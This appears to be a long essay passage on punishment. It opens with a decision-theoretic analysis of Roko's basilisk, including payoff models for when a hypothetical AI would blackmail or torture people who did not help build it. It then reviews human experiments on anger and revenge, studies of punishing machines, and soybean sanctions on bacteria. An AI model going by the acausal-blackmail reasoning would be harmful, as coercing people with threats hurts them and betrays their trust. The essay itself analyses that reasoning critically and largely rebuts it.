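Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot in the comments, deleted the post within about four hours and banned the topic. The ban lasted until October 2015. Many outsiders concluded that LessWrong's users believed the argument and were terrified of it. According to Bensinger, other commenters had promptly rejected it, but the ban gave users little chance to say so.

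Yudkowsky later explained that he had never thought Roko's version was right. He was indignant that Roko had immediately made public an idea that Roko himself believed would get people tortured, and he worried that another variant might work. He has since called removing the post a huge mistake.

Some people were distressed all the same. Roko's post mentioned someone at Yudkowsky's institute who had nightmares about the idea, and Roko later wished he had never come across it. RationalWiki reports a 2016 survey of LessWrong's wider community in which 8.8% of 1,606 respondents said they had felt anxious about the basilisk. Another 11.8% said they had, but only because they worried about everything. The respondents chose to take part, so the figures may not represent the community. Some respondents may also have felt anxious about the argument while thinking it was wrong.

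### Why punish once the AI exists?

The main objection is that by the time the AI can punish anyone, it already exists. Hurting the people who held back would use resources without changing what they did. The rule for a single decision to punish leads to the same conclusion. Punishment would prevent no future losses, because nobody can fail to create an AI that is already running.

Under causal decision theory, the most widely held theory of rational choice among specialists, an agent picks the act with the best expected effects, and no act can affect the past. Even someone who could read the code of an AI that reasons this way in advance would see that it was not going to punish, and so would find no threat in it.

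A causal AI could still have one reason to punish people for old failures. The punishment might frighten others who are watching, much as the chain store's price war in one town frightens competitors in the next. But punishing people who get in its way now would usually send its subjects a clearer message than punishing people who didn't donate decades ago.

A causal agent might also see that it would do better if it always carried out its threats, and rewrite itself to do so. It would do this only for the sake of future threats, since it thinks the rewrite can't influence anything earlier. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a similar limitation from the victim's side, in a problem called retro blackmail. The victim could protect itself by vowing now to refuse all such demands, but a causal agent doesn't take the vow, because it treats the choice that matters to the blackmailer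 as independent of its own present choice. So an AI that starts out causal would not turn itself into the basilisk, which would have to reason differently from the beginning.

### Choosing policies instead of acts

Some decision theorists think that causal reasoning is wrong in cases where someone else can predict what you will do. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor who is almost never wrong offers you two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000, and the other is opaque and contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The boxes are already filled, so someone who reasons causally takes both and almost always leaves with $1,000, while people who take only the opaque box almost always leave with $1 million.

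Something similar happens when an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Causal agents defect, as they would against anyone else. An agent that recognised that its copy must make the same choice would cooperate, and both would do better.

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory was an attempt to get the better result in both cases. The agent chooses as if it were settling the output of the calculation it is running, and therefore also the output of every copy or accurate model of that calculation, whenever it runs. Updateless decision theory, which the cryptographer Wei Dai developed afterwards, has the agent choose a whole policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to everything it might observe. It picks the policy that is best overall, and then follows it even in situations where a different act would now be better for it. *Functional Decision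 Theory* (2017) presents a later theory of the same family. (Timeless decision theory was still unfinished when Roko wrote. Yudkowsky's long paper on it put off the formal statement of the procedure.)

Under these theories, unlike under causal decision theory, the AI may have a reason to punish. Suppose people in 2010 could accurately predict whether the AI would punish. An AI with a policy of punishing would then have had more helpers than one without it, and an agent that chooses between whole policies can count those helpers as a reason to punish. No signal travels back in time, and the policy matters before the AI exists only because people's predictions match it. People discussing the basilisk call this acausal blackmail, a threat that works through the victim's own model of the threatener without any message passing between them.

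The comparison with Newcomb's problem also shows a weakness in Roko's argument, which requires an ordinary person to predict a superhuman mind that nobody has built yet. The AI is the player choosing boxes, and the human is the predictor. Punishing is like giving up the $1,000, and the extra helpers are like the $1 million, which is there only if the predictor foresaw that choice. In the original problem, the predictor is the superhuman mind and the player is an ordinary person.

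### A worked case

Suppose 1,000 people know about the AI, and none of them would help without a threat. Let q be the share who help only because the AI's actual policy is to punish those who don't. Each helper is worth G to the AI, and punishing each of the others costs it C. The policy pays only if

qG > (1−q)C, which rearranges to q > C/(G+C).

With G = 10 and C = 1, q must exceed 1/11, or about 9%. In a population of 1,000, if q is 20%, the AI gains 2,000 from its 200 helpers and spends 800 on punishing everyone else. If q is 5%, it gains 500 and spends 950, so it would do better to leave everyone alone.

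Even if many people believe in the basilisk, q can be zero. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 help out of fear because they read about the basilisk in a blog post, which would have said the same thing whatever the AI's real policy was. The AI gets those 300 helpers whether or not it punishes the other 700, so q is zero. Punishing the 700 would lower its payoff by 700 and gain it nothing.

| Among 1,000 people who know of the AI | Help if it will punish | Help if it will not | q | Net result of punishing |
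|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 can read its real policy and give in | 200 | 0 | 20% | +1,200 |
| 50 can read its real policy and give in | 50 | 0 | 5% | −450 |
| 300 believe a rumour | 300 | 300 | 0% | −700 |
| 300 believe a rumour, but 10 of them could tell if it were false | 300 | 290 | 1% | −600 |

In the last two cases the AI has fewer people to punish, because most of the believers would have helped anyway. But it would break even only if 70 of the 300 helpers could tell the difference between an AI that would punish them and one that wouldn't.

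People can't read the code of an AI that doesn't exist. They can guess at its policy from general arguments, but those arguments would be the same whether or not the AI turned out to punish, so q is very close to zero for humans. It might be much higher for two programs that can read each other's code, so policies of this kind deserve more attention in dealings between artificial agents than in Roko's scenario.

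A defender of the argument could reply that G is enormous, because each helper might end a great deal of death and suffering sooner. If G were a million times C, q would need to be only about one in a million. But if q is exactly zero, the size of G makes no difference. Some people who foresaw the threat might also fight the AI. In the first row of the table, 120 such people doing 10 units of damage each would cancel the whole gain.

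### Bluffing and refusing

Yudkowsky argued on Reddit in 2014 that a blackmailing AI would do best if its victims believed its threat but it never carried the threat out, because it would get their help without having to punish anyone. Victims could prevent this only if they knew the AI well enough to tell a bluff from a real threat. Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed this way even if they tried. It is also hard to see why anyone would try, since the better they could detect a bluff, the more reason the AI would have to carry out its threat.

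He also argued that people should refuse blackmail as a matter of policy, while still accepting trades that benefit both sides. If threatening you never works, a calculating agent has no reason to do it. *Functional Decision Theory* gives the example of an agent called Fiona who receives a blackmail letter from someone who can predict her response. She compares a world in which her decision procedure pays with one in which it refuses. In the second, the blackmailer would have foreseen the refusal and never sent the letter. Fiona would therefore refuse even with the letter in hand, so a blackmailer who can predict her doesn't send one.

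Whether refusing blackmail is better than paying depends on how often people who refuse are harmed anyway. Suppose a person who pays loses 1, and a person who suffers the threatened harm loses 10. If blackmailers always threaten people who would pay, those people lose 1 each time. People who would refuse lose 10 if a blackmailer misjudges them and carries out the threat, and nothing otherwise. Refusing is better as long as this happens to them less than one time in ten.

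A person who refuses the basilisk is in a slightly different position from Fiona, because the AI may be dealing with a whole population. In the first row of the table, 200 people give in and the AI punishes the 800 who don't. One more refusal would hardly change its calculation. The refusers are safe if nearly everyone refuses, or if the AI can tell in advance who would give in, since it then has no reason to punish the rest. A blackmailer that could predict every individual perfectly would threaten only the people who were going to comply, so it would never have to punish anyone.

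Refusal also needs a way to deal with an opponent that has committed first. Yudkowsky suggests making sure that the opponent gains nothing by committing. Suppose two people have to divide $10, and one demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing. If the other thinks $5 is fair, he can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then brings in slightly less than $5 on average, so the first person would have done better to ask for a fair share, however early he committed. The idea is attractive, but it isn't a complete theory of blackmail. In his angry 2010 comment, Yudkowsky called the policy of refusing obvious, but admitted that nobody had yet proved it formally.

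### Rival AIs and benevolent ones

The basilisk resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that you should live as a believer because you would give up only something finite, while the possible reward or punishment is infinite. A standard reply is that there may be many gods, including one who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Similarly, an AI might punish people who helped to build it. The supercomputer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" torments the last humans because it hates its own existence. If you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance of an AI that tortures those who didn't help it, and the same chance of one that tortures those who did, helping only exchanges one risk for the other.

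The reply requires the two risks to be roughly equal, which is hard to show, but nobody has a good way to show that they are unequal either. Yudkowsky raised the possibility of an opposing AI in the original discussion. RationalWiki reports that in 2020 Roko accepted both the comparison with Pascal's wager and the refutation.

Another objection is that a benevolent AI would not torture people. In the worked case, this means C should include the punished person's suffering. If that raises C from 1 to 90 while G stays at 10, then q must exceed 90%. Roko would presumably answer that G should rise too, because the AI also cares about everyone it could have saved. If the threat brought the AI into existence one day sooner, a strict utilitarian would have to weigh the victims' suffering against up to 150,000 deaths.

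Yudkowsky rejected the idea that a friendly AI would reason like this, since torture and blackmail are contrary to what most people value. He put the probability of a friendly AI torturing those who hadn't helped it at about zero, and said he would build a different AI if he ever expected a design to do so. That answer is sensible for someone who can predict what his design will do and is free to change it, but other builders might not meet either condition.

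The objection also doesn't apply to an AI that was never benevolent. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* imagines a lawless superintelligence heading a government. The AI wants to have existed as early as possible because this gives it an advantage over its competitors, and it already routinely threatens torture. The essay calls the scenario unlikely but terrifying. Cruelty makes C smaller but doesn't raise q, so this AI would still gain nothing from punishing people who couldn't have known its real policy. It would be more likely to punish old opponents as a warning to its living subjects. Governments have long done this, and it requires no unusual decision theory.

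### If the AI has a retributive preference

Now suppose the AI has a retributive preference, and values each punishment of someone it regards as a wrongdoer at V. The net cost of each punishment falls from C to C − V. With G = 10, C = 1 and V = 0.5, the policy is worthwhile if q exceeds about 5%, compared with 9% before. With V = 2, the AI gains 1 from each punishment, so the policy is worthwhile even if q is zero.

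Most of the replies above then fail. Punishing still can't change the past, but this AI isn't trying to do that, and it would punish even under causal decision theory. It has no reason to bluff, because it wants to carry out the threat. It also doesn't matter that people couldn't inspect its policy. A policy of refusing gives no protection either, because the threat no longer depends on whether it works. With the numbers from the blackmail example, someone who refuses loses 10 and someone who pays loses 1.

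The practical objections are less affected. The AI's resources have other uses, so it would punish people only if the pleasure of doing so were worth more to it than the best of those uses. If the people it wants to punish are dead, it would need to reconstruct them from information that may no longer exist, and it might not accept a simulation as the person who did wrong. The rival AIs also remain a reason not to act on the scenario, since nobody knows which preference a future AI would have or what it would count as an offence.

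The objection from benevolence partly holds. A preference for retribution doesn't by itself show that an AI is malevolent, but torturing someone for donating too little goes far beyond the proportionate suffering that most defenders of retribution have in mind.

A retributive AI would also have to care whether its victims were to blame, while an AI interested only in incentives would not. The novelist Charles Stross argued that if a powerful AI develops by repeatedly improving a much simpler one, people today have only a remote and indirect part in its existence. Blaming them for its late arrival, he wrote, would be like punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee what her descendants would do. An AI that had learned its sense of wrongdoing from humans would more plausibly condemn cruelty or theft than a failure to donate to AI research.

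## What experiments on people show about anger and punishment

Economists and psychologists have tested whether emotion causes people to punish by asking them how they feel when they punish, and by making them angrier or calmer to see what changes. They usually let volunteers cheat each other out of small sums of money, then let the victims pay to punish the cheaters. The results support a causal role for emotion fairly well, but leave doubt about which emotion is responsible. They also show that angry people want something more specific than for the other side to suffer.

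### Three games

In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) suggests how to divide a sum of money with another (the responder). If the responder accepts, both get their shares, and if not, neither gets anything. According to *A review of neuroeconomic gameplay in psychiatric disorders*, proposers tend to offer 30 to 50% of the money, and responders tend to reject offers below about 30%. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible. Rejecting an offer is costly punishment, because someone who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to take $8 from the proposer.

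The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. Suppose four players have $20 each and can put any part of it into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, regardless of who contributed. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with $32. But each dollar in the pot returns only 40 cents to the person who put it there. A player who contributes nothing while the others contribute everything ends up with $44, and the others get $24. Experimenters often add a second stage in which players can pay to reduce each other's earnings, for instance by spending $1 to take $3 away from another player. As *Inequality aversion and prosocial punishment* notes, participants routinely punish low contributors, even in games with a single round, where punishing cannot bring them more cooperation later.

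In the third-party punishment game, a player called the dictator divides money with a recipient who has no say. An onlooker then learns what the dictator did and can spend money to reduce the dictator's earnings. Onlookers are often willing to punish stingy dictators. Researchers have found this in laboratories in industrialised countries and in small-scale societies, among children as well as adults. Krasnow et al. (2016) point out that if onlookers wanted only to maximise their own earnings, they would never pay to punish in a single anonymous round, and dictators who expected this would keep everything.

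For a sense of how common punishment is, the investment newsletter klementoninvesting, in *Worse than Schadenfreude*, gives averages from a 2025 meta-study by Karakostas and colleagues. People reject the proposed division in about 25% of cases. When one player has robbed another and the victim gets a chance to retaliate, about 60% of victims take it, and they destroy about half of the robber's money. (Researchers now run language models through the same games.)

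### Does anger cause the punishment?

Most later studies build on the work of the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, they found that cooperators were widely willing to punish free-riders, players who contribute little and live off the others' contributions, even though punishing cost them money and brought them no material benefit. In further experiments, published in 2002, cooperation flourished when players could punish and broke down when they couldn't. Fehr and Gächter concluded that negative emotions towards free-riders were the immediate cause of the punishment.

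In many experiments of this kind, the players play repeatedly but never meet the same partners twice. As Elster (2005) explains, a punisher therefore can't benefit if the offender behaves better afterwards, but the offender's later partners can. Fehr called this "altruistic punishment" for that reason. "Altruistic" here describes who benefits, so an altruistic punisher may still be furious.

Anger accompanies punishment. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* lists many studies in which people who paid to punish reported anger or showed physical signs of arousal. These findings alone don't show that anger causes punishment, because an unfair offer might cause both. But in four of the listed studies, researchers induced anger, and people then punished more often. One of the four, by Seip and colleagues, provides very direct evidence that anger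 causes punishment. It separated anger from the judgement that something was unfair, and found that the anger triggered punishment but the judgement alone did not.

If anger drives punishment, giving people another outlet for it might reduce punishment. *Heartbeat and Economic Decisions* describes an ultimatum experiment by Xiao and Houser in which responders were less likely to reject unfair offers when they could send the proposer a message at no cost. Dickinson and Masclet found a similar effect of venting in the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment of *Communicating emotions*, people punished less when they could communicate their feelings to the other player, but not when they could only express them privately. If venting were enough, expressing feelings privately should also have reduced punishment, so the wronged player seems to want the other player to know about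 their anger.

If anger drives punishment, the wish to punish should fade as the anger does, but the evidence from studies of delay is more mixed. *Venganza y placer*, in El País (Uruguay), reports a 2021 study from Virginia Commonwealth University in which 58% of people preferred immediate revenge to waiting for a later opportunity. David Chester, a psychologist who co-wrote the study, concluded that people prefer impulsive revenge to the cold and calculated kind, though a large minority, 42%, did not show that preference. PsyPost's *People who feel treated unfairly often target uninvolved outsiders instead of perpetrators* describes an experiment in which 24 people decided how to split money with a partner, and 83% of them kept most of it. Their partners' mood worsened, and they went on to treat other people unfairly. The researchers tried interrupting this with a compulsory three-minute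 break or a chance to write a message, and writing calmed the victims. Treating an uninvolved outsider unfairly isn't punishment, because the outsider did nothing, so anger can lead to harm without leading to punishment.

Some results count against anger in particular as the explanation for punishment. *A probabilistic map of emotional experiences during competitive social interactions* used a neural network to estimate what people were likely feeling when they chose to punish in an ultimatum game. Sadness ranked first at 13.5%, followed by disappointment at 12.8% and disgust at 12.5%, with anger fifth at 10.3%. The gaps are small, and people who have just received an insulting offer probably feel several of these emotions at once. Still, people don't ordinarily describe sadness as an urge to retaliate, so the study fits an explanation based on negative emotion in general better than one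 based on anger.

Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, raise a more basic doubt about whether anger explains why people reject unfair offers. They compared the ultimatum game with the impunity game, in which the proposer keeps their share even if the responder rejects the offer, and recorded responders' brain waves and facial muscles for signs of anger. If people reject unfair offers because anger overwhelms them, they should do so in both games, but if they reject because they care about who gets what, they should stop when rejection no longer affects the proposer. Rejections fell to a minimum in the impunity game, and Buskens and colleagues concluded that preferences explain the behaviour better than emotions do.

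Yamagishi and colleagues found in 2009 that some people reject unfair offers in games like this, even when the proposer will never know. Rejecting leaves the responder with nothing and the proposer's money untouched, so it makes the outcome less equal. In *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* (2012), Ma, Li and colleagues suspected that Yamagishi's subjects might have been protecting their reputations because the anonymity wasn't strict enough. They ran modified games with stricter anonymity and still concluded that negative emotions can drive rejection.

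The two findings are easier to reconcile than the titles suggest. Some people will give up money in disgust even when this takes nothing from the person who offended them, but far more will do so when it does. Anger is directed at someone, so it isn't surprising that angry people lose interest in a gesture that can't affect that person. Buskens and colleagues' result counts against the view that punishment is a blind outburst, but much less against the view that anger makes people want to punish the proposer.

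### Being robbed and being worse off

A cheat usually both makes his victim poorer and ends up richer than the victim. If people punish him because of the loss, their emotion looks like anger, but if they punish him because he is now ahead, it looks more like envy.

Raihani and McAuliffe (2012), in *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, designed a game to separate these two motives. They recruited 560 people online and paired them up. The first player started with 70 cents, and the second started with 10, 30 or 70. The second player could steal 20 cents from the first, who could then pay 10 cents to take 30 away from the second. Every victim therefore lost 20 cents and had 50 left, but the thief had 30, 50 or 90 before any punishment.

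On average, 24% of players punished a thief and 12% punished someone who had stolen nothing. Theft made punishment more likely only when the thief ended up with more than the victim, not when the thief was still poorer or the two were level. Raihani and McAuliffe concluded that people were reacting to having less than the thief, and not simply trying to return a loss. But each of the six conditions had only about 47 of the 280 potential punishers, so a modest desire for revenge could easily have gone undetected.

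Marczyk (2017), in *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality*, pointed out that nobody in this design could fall behind without also being robbed. His own experiment with 309 people therefore included cases where the other player destroyed some of the participant's points, and cases where the other player gained points at no cost to the participant. He also made punishment free, so that nobody who wanted to punish would hold back to avoid paying. The other player was fictitious. The percentages of participants who chose to deduct points were as follows:

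| What the other player did | Participant still ahead | The two now equal | Other player now ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took 20 points from the participant | 39% | 47% | 75% |
| Destroyed 20 of the participant's points | 53% | 51% | 63% |
| Gained 20 points at no cost to the participant | 19% | 14% | 18% |

The top row replicates Raihani and McAuliffe's finding that people punish a thief most when he ends up with more than they have. But the bottom row is hard to reconcile with their conclusion. When the other player ended up with more without taking anything, only 18% of participants deducted points, although it would have cost them nothing. After a loss, roughly half or more deducted points in most cases, even when the other player was still poorer than they were.

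Two years before Marczyk's paper, Raihani had returned to the question with a much larger sample. In *Human punishment is motivated by both a desire for revenge and a desire for equality*, Bone and Raihani recruited 4,912 people for a similar game. For some victims, each 5 cents they spent took 15 cents from the thief, so punishing could close the gap between them. For others, each 5 cents took only 5, which left the gap unchanged. With the stronger penalty, 4% of players punished an honest partner, 19% punished a thief who had not got ahead of them, and 34% punished a thief who had. With the weaker penalty, the figures were 3%, 6% and 10%. The smaller experiment had missed the punishment of thieves who had not got ahead, which was seen here with the stronger penalty.

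A few people will pay to hurt a thief even when it doesn't make payoffs more equal, which looks like revenge. Yet when victims whom the thief had overtaken punished with the stronger penalty, they most often spent exactly enough to make the two payoffs equal. When the same 5 cents did only a third as much harm, the share of overtaken victims who punished fell from 34% to 10%. Whatever they felt, most of them were still considering how much harm their money would do, as one would expect from Reed and DeScioli's account of emotions.

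The most careful test so far is probably *Punishment is strongly motivated by revenge and weakly motivated by inequity aversion* (2021). Its title gives the result. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and recruited 2,426 Americans. In The Conversation's *The urge to punish is not only about revenge*, they emphasise the weaker motive, and say that unfairness alone can upset people enough that they punish those who benefit from it.

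Older evidence supports that weaker motive. Marczyk describes a game by Dawes and colleagues in which groups of four received different random incomes, and each player could pay one unit to add three to someone else's income or take three away. Players mostly spent their money making the richest poorer and the poorest richer. According to Raihani and McAuliffe, the low earners felt negative emotions towards the high earners, although the high earners had only been lucky. Marczyk objects that everyone could give and take, so players may have been penalising the rich in advance for expected stinginess.

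Envy seems to explain a small amount of punishment by itself and to add a good deal to punishment that a theft has already provoked. It can also lead people to harm others who have done nothing wrong. The same newsletter summary of Karakostas and colleagues' meta-study describes "joy of destruction" games, in which players can secretly destroy a stranger's money without gaining anything. About one in three do so, and they destroy about 30% of it. This is spite rather than punishment, because there was no offence. None of these games tests jealousy, because the players are strangers with no relationship to lose.

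### What punishers want

In a single anonymous round, punishing someone can't make anyone treat the punisher better, so researchers have usually taken punishment in such games as evidence of a retributive motive. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* questions this inference, because the offender will deal with other people after the experiment, and a player might pay to punish him so that he treats them better.

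Bone and Raihani offer a different explanation. Human psychology may have evolved when people rarely dealt with strangers they would never see again, so the desire for revenge usually deterred cheats. People would then feel the same desire in the laboratory, even though revenge can't achieve anything there. If that is right, the desire evolved for an instrumental reason, deterrence, but the people who feel it want revenge for its own sake.

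But the preference may not be for suffering as such. Andras Molnar, a decision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues tested whether punishers care about what the offender believes. They found that people wanted offenders to know why they were being punished, and found very little evidence that people merely wanted them to suffer. Those who would otherwise have punished harshly accepted a milder penalty if they could explain the reason. The wish to deter later offences didn't account for these results. Presumably, even a very large fine wouldn't satisfy such a punisher if the offender put it down to bad luck.

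This explains the puzzle about venting rather well. Sending the offender a message achieves part of what people want from punishment, but writing a note that nobody reads achieves none of it. This also gives some support to Feinberg's view that punishment expresses condemnation, at least as a description of what human punishers want, though it doesn't make condemnation part of the definition of punishment.

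Punishing can feel good, too. El País (Uruguay) reports on a University of Würzburg analysis of 53 research projects with more than 14,000 participants, most of it about petty revenge for everyday conflicts. Participants imagined getting back at people who had hurt them, and some took out their frustration on voodoo dolls. They felt satisfaction and pleasure, and lasting regret did not necessarily follow. Unlike real revenge, though, imagining it or stabbing a doll doesn't put a friendship or anyone's safety at risk.

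Reputation is harder to rule out in these experiments than deterrence. A player might punish to look like someone who won't be pushed around, or, as an onlooker, like someone who stands up for others. Elster notes that in several experiments even the experimenter can't tell who made which choice, and participants have credible assurances of this. People still punish, so they can't all be consciously trying to improve their image. But they might have learned or inherited the habit because it helps their reputation when others are watching, and an angry person doesn't need to know about that benefit. Evidence that punishment improves a person's reputation is therefore compatible with evidence that anger drives it.

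Onlookers may also punish partly because the experiment gives them no other way to respond. In one of the six experiments in *An exploration of third parties’ preference for compensation over punishment*, 201 people read about a man, Mark, who divided $100 with a different person in each of several games. In one version he shared equally, and in the other he kept most of the money every time. The participants then had an imaginary $50 to spend on his next game. Each dollar could add $3 to the next person's money or take $3 from Mark. Across the six experiments, third parties preferred compensating the victim to punishing the offender. The money was hypothetical, at least in Mark's case, which makes generosity easier. Still, given this preference for compensation, the standard game, in which punishment is the only remedy, probably exaggerates how punitive onlookers are.

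### Evidence from the brain

In 2003, Sanfey and colleagues scanned people playing the ultimatum game and found activity in the anterior insula, a region deep in the folds of the brain, when players received unfair offers. Many people have taken this as a sign of disgust or anger, though the scans may not settle whether emotion is at work. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* reports that people reject significantly fewer unfair offers when they believe they are playing against a computer than when they believe they are playing against a human. The money is the same in both cases, so people's beliefs about the other player must matter.

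Insula activity is hard to interpret because the insula has several functions. *Video games as stimuli in neuroimaging studies* reports a follow-up in which participants also played on behalf of other people. The insula responded to unfair offers in both cases, but the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, responded only when the participant was the one treated unfairly. The insula might therefore register that an offer breaks a norm of fairness, while the feeling might come from elsewhere. *Neural components of altruistic punishment* cites an experiment in which high insula activity went with choosing an equal division between two groups of children, with no wrongdoer to punish. This activity has been interpreted as a negative feeling about inequity, which remains possible. Meta-analyses of scanning studies find that unfair offers engage regions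 linked to emotion, deliberate thought and reward, according to *A review of neuroeconomic gameplay*.

The reward finding has a similar weakness. De Quervain and colleagues reported in 2004 that punishing activates reward centres in the brain, which Raihani and McAuliffe take to mean that it relieves negative emotions and is satisfying in itself. Activity in a reward centre is good evidence that someone is getting something they value, but it can't show whether that is the offender's loss, a fairer result, or the thought that the offender will behave better next time. A person who punished for purely instrumental reasons would presumably also be pleased when the punishment worked.

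Studies of brain damage come closer to removing emotion. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex have reduced emotional responses, yet *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that they reject more unfair offers than other people do. If punishment depended on emotion in any simple way, they should reject fewer. One interpretation is that the damage leaves anger intact but removes a restraint on it, so the patients overreact to bad offers. But the same patients seem unusually unemotional in moral dilemmas, where they are more willing to approve of pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save several others.

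That review concludes that a simple account based on altered emotion can't explain both results. It points out that the ultimatum game involved real money, while the dilemmas asked only what someone ought to do. A patient might answer hypothetical questions calmly and still lose his temper over an actual insult. Whatever explains the difference, the results don't show that people can punish without emotion, because nobody has shown that the patients had none while punishing.

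Experiments on self-control suggest that rejecting an unfair offer is often the more impulsive choice. In *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making*, most people rejected unequal splits, but those who were better at holding back a response in a separate button-pressing task accepted more of them and earned more. Giving people a second mental task at the same time confirmed that accepting drew on limited self-control. A responder who calms down and calculates behaves more like the unemotional players of game theory. The experiment didn't test whether participants would be as forgiving towards someone they expected to meet every day, a situation in which punishment is often the rational choice in game theory.

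People punish more often when experimenters make them angry, which shows that anger is one cause of punishment. But in the same studies, some people usually punish even though nothing beyond the offence itself has provoked them, and the studies can't rule out that these people decided calmly. To show that punishment requires emotion, an experimenter would have to give people without emotions good reasons to punish and find that they never did. No such people are available, and even a perfect experiment would settle the question only for humans.

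### When the offender is a machine

People also punish things that they don't believe can suffer, and evidently get angry at them too. Eng and Yam, in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, compared human offenders with algorithms and other machines in a series of experiments. Dolan (2026), in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*, reports that the more than 6,000 participants got about as angry at an unfair machine as at an unfair human and retaliated just as often, at their own expense.

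The lower rejection rates against computers suggest that people tolerate more from a machine, but other experiments don't consistently show this. Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, found that players generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, whether the algorithm imitated people, maximised its gains or came with no explanation. But players were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a human. *Social preferences toward humans and machines* tested this directly with 1,198 participants, who reciprocated much more strongly when they knew that a person would receive the machine's earnings than when they knew that nobody would.

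Researchers have published more than 160 studies of how people cooperate with machines, and the instructions differ greatly in what they tell participants about where the machine's money goes. These differences may explain many of the conflicting results. A responder may reject a computer's offer in order to hurt the computer's owner, or may see no point in rejecting it if there is no owner to hurt.

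Anger at machines also depends on the attitude people think lies behind the offence, as in Strawson's example of the trodden hand. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Die fehlende Wut auf Algorithmen* reports eight experiments with almost 4,000 people in the United States, Canada and Norway, most of them about sexist discrimination at work. Participants were less angry when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, because they assumed the person was prejudiced. Many thought the company shouldn't be legally liable for what its algorithm did. In a poster on experiments with unfair allocations of money, Zhang (2024) likewise found that people blamed an AI less than a human and had less desire to punish it.

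It is unclear why these participants were less angry and Eng and Yam's were not. Personal loss alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Zhang's participants lost something themselves, as did Eng and Yam's, at least in the experiments with money. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) treats the public desire to punish AI as a set of open questions, which still seems right.

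People sometimes punish machines to change them. Participants who knew that their choices in the ultimatum game would train an AI rejected more unfair offers, giving up earnings to do so, even when they would never meet the trained system. This resembles Fehr and Gächter's altruistic punishment, because any benefit goes to whoever deals with the system next.

Punishing a machine doesn't reliably bring satisfaction, however. In one study, Eng and Yam's participants felt less strongly that justice had been done after punishing a machine than after punishing a human, but only some of these results held up in the next two studies. A further study tested whether punishment fails with machines because it can't communicate anything to them or because it can't make them suffer in return. According to Dolan, people felt more strongly that justice had been done if the machine responded to the punishment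 by sounding hurt or by promising fairer offers. The promise involved no show of pain, which suggests that these people, like Molnar's punishers, wanted a sign that the offender had understood, and a line of text from a program could provide one.

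## Punishment by plants, animals and impersonal institutions

Experimenters can't recruit people without emotions, but they can study plants, animals and institutions that penalize partners who fail to cooperate. Soybeans are the clearest case because a plant has no nervous system in which anger could arise. Emotion is harder to rule out in animals, and institutions follow rules that people wrote.

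### Soybeans and idle bacteria

Soybeans host soil bacteria called rhizobia in small lumps on their roots called nodules. The bacteria fix nitrogen, turning nitrogen gas from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Fixing nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could otherwise use to multiply. Several strains usually share a plant, so a strain that fixed no nitrogen could live off the others' work, like a free-rider in a public goods game. The plant can't reliably keep such strains out of its roots.

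In experiments published in 2003, researchers in California and Edinburgh tested whether soybeans respond to this. To get cheating bacteria that were otherwise identical to cooperative ones, they took a strain that normally fixes nitrogen and replaced the air around its nodules with argon and oxygen, which cut fixation to an estimated 1% of normal. They treated whole plants, one half of a plant's divided root system, and single nodules, and compared them with nodules in ordinary air.

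The bacteria that could not fix nitrogen had about 50% less reproductive success and survived less well over five months in sand. A shortage of nitrogen in the bacteria themselves probably does not explain this, because the researchers calculated that fixing nitrogen at even 1% of the normal rate would have let them quadruple their numbers during the ten-day single-nodule experiment.

The plant apparently restricted the bacteria's oxygen supply. Within 48 hours the idle nodules contained less oxygen, and the plant-controlled barrier that oxygen passes through to enter them had become less permeable. If the plant had instead starved the bacteria of sugar, they would have used less oxygen, and the level inside the nodules would have risen.

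These bacteria weren't at fault, because the experimenters had taken away their nitrogen. The plant was like a seller who cuts off an honest buyer because a bank lost the payment, except that a plant can't respond to an explanation.

### Punishment or a better use of resources?

Biologists call this response a sanction, but the plant may only be putting its resources where they bring the best return. In *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, West, Kiers and colleagues use a model to show that a plant can benefit directly by supplying more to the nodules that fix more nitrogen. The plant gains even if the idle bacteria come to no harm, so by that test it is protecting itself, as a seller does by no longer shipping goods to a buyer who doesn't pay.

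Some later work suggests that plants do more than withdraw supplies. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* reports that a relative of alfalfa shuts down the functions that support the bacteria and also activates its defences against them. *Managing Friends and Foes* describes plants rewarding good strains with carbon and, as a separate response, punishing poor ones by making the plant cells they live in age and die. But killing those cells could also be a way of containing a parasite, so it doesn't settle whether plants punish. The review *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* considered it unclear whether plants actively penalise inefficient nodules.

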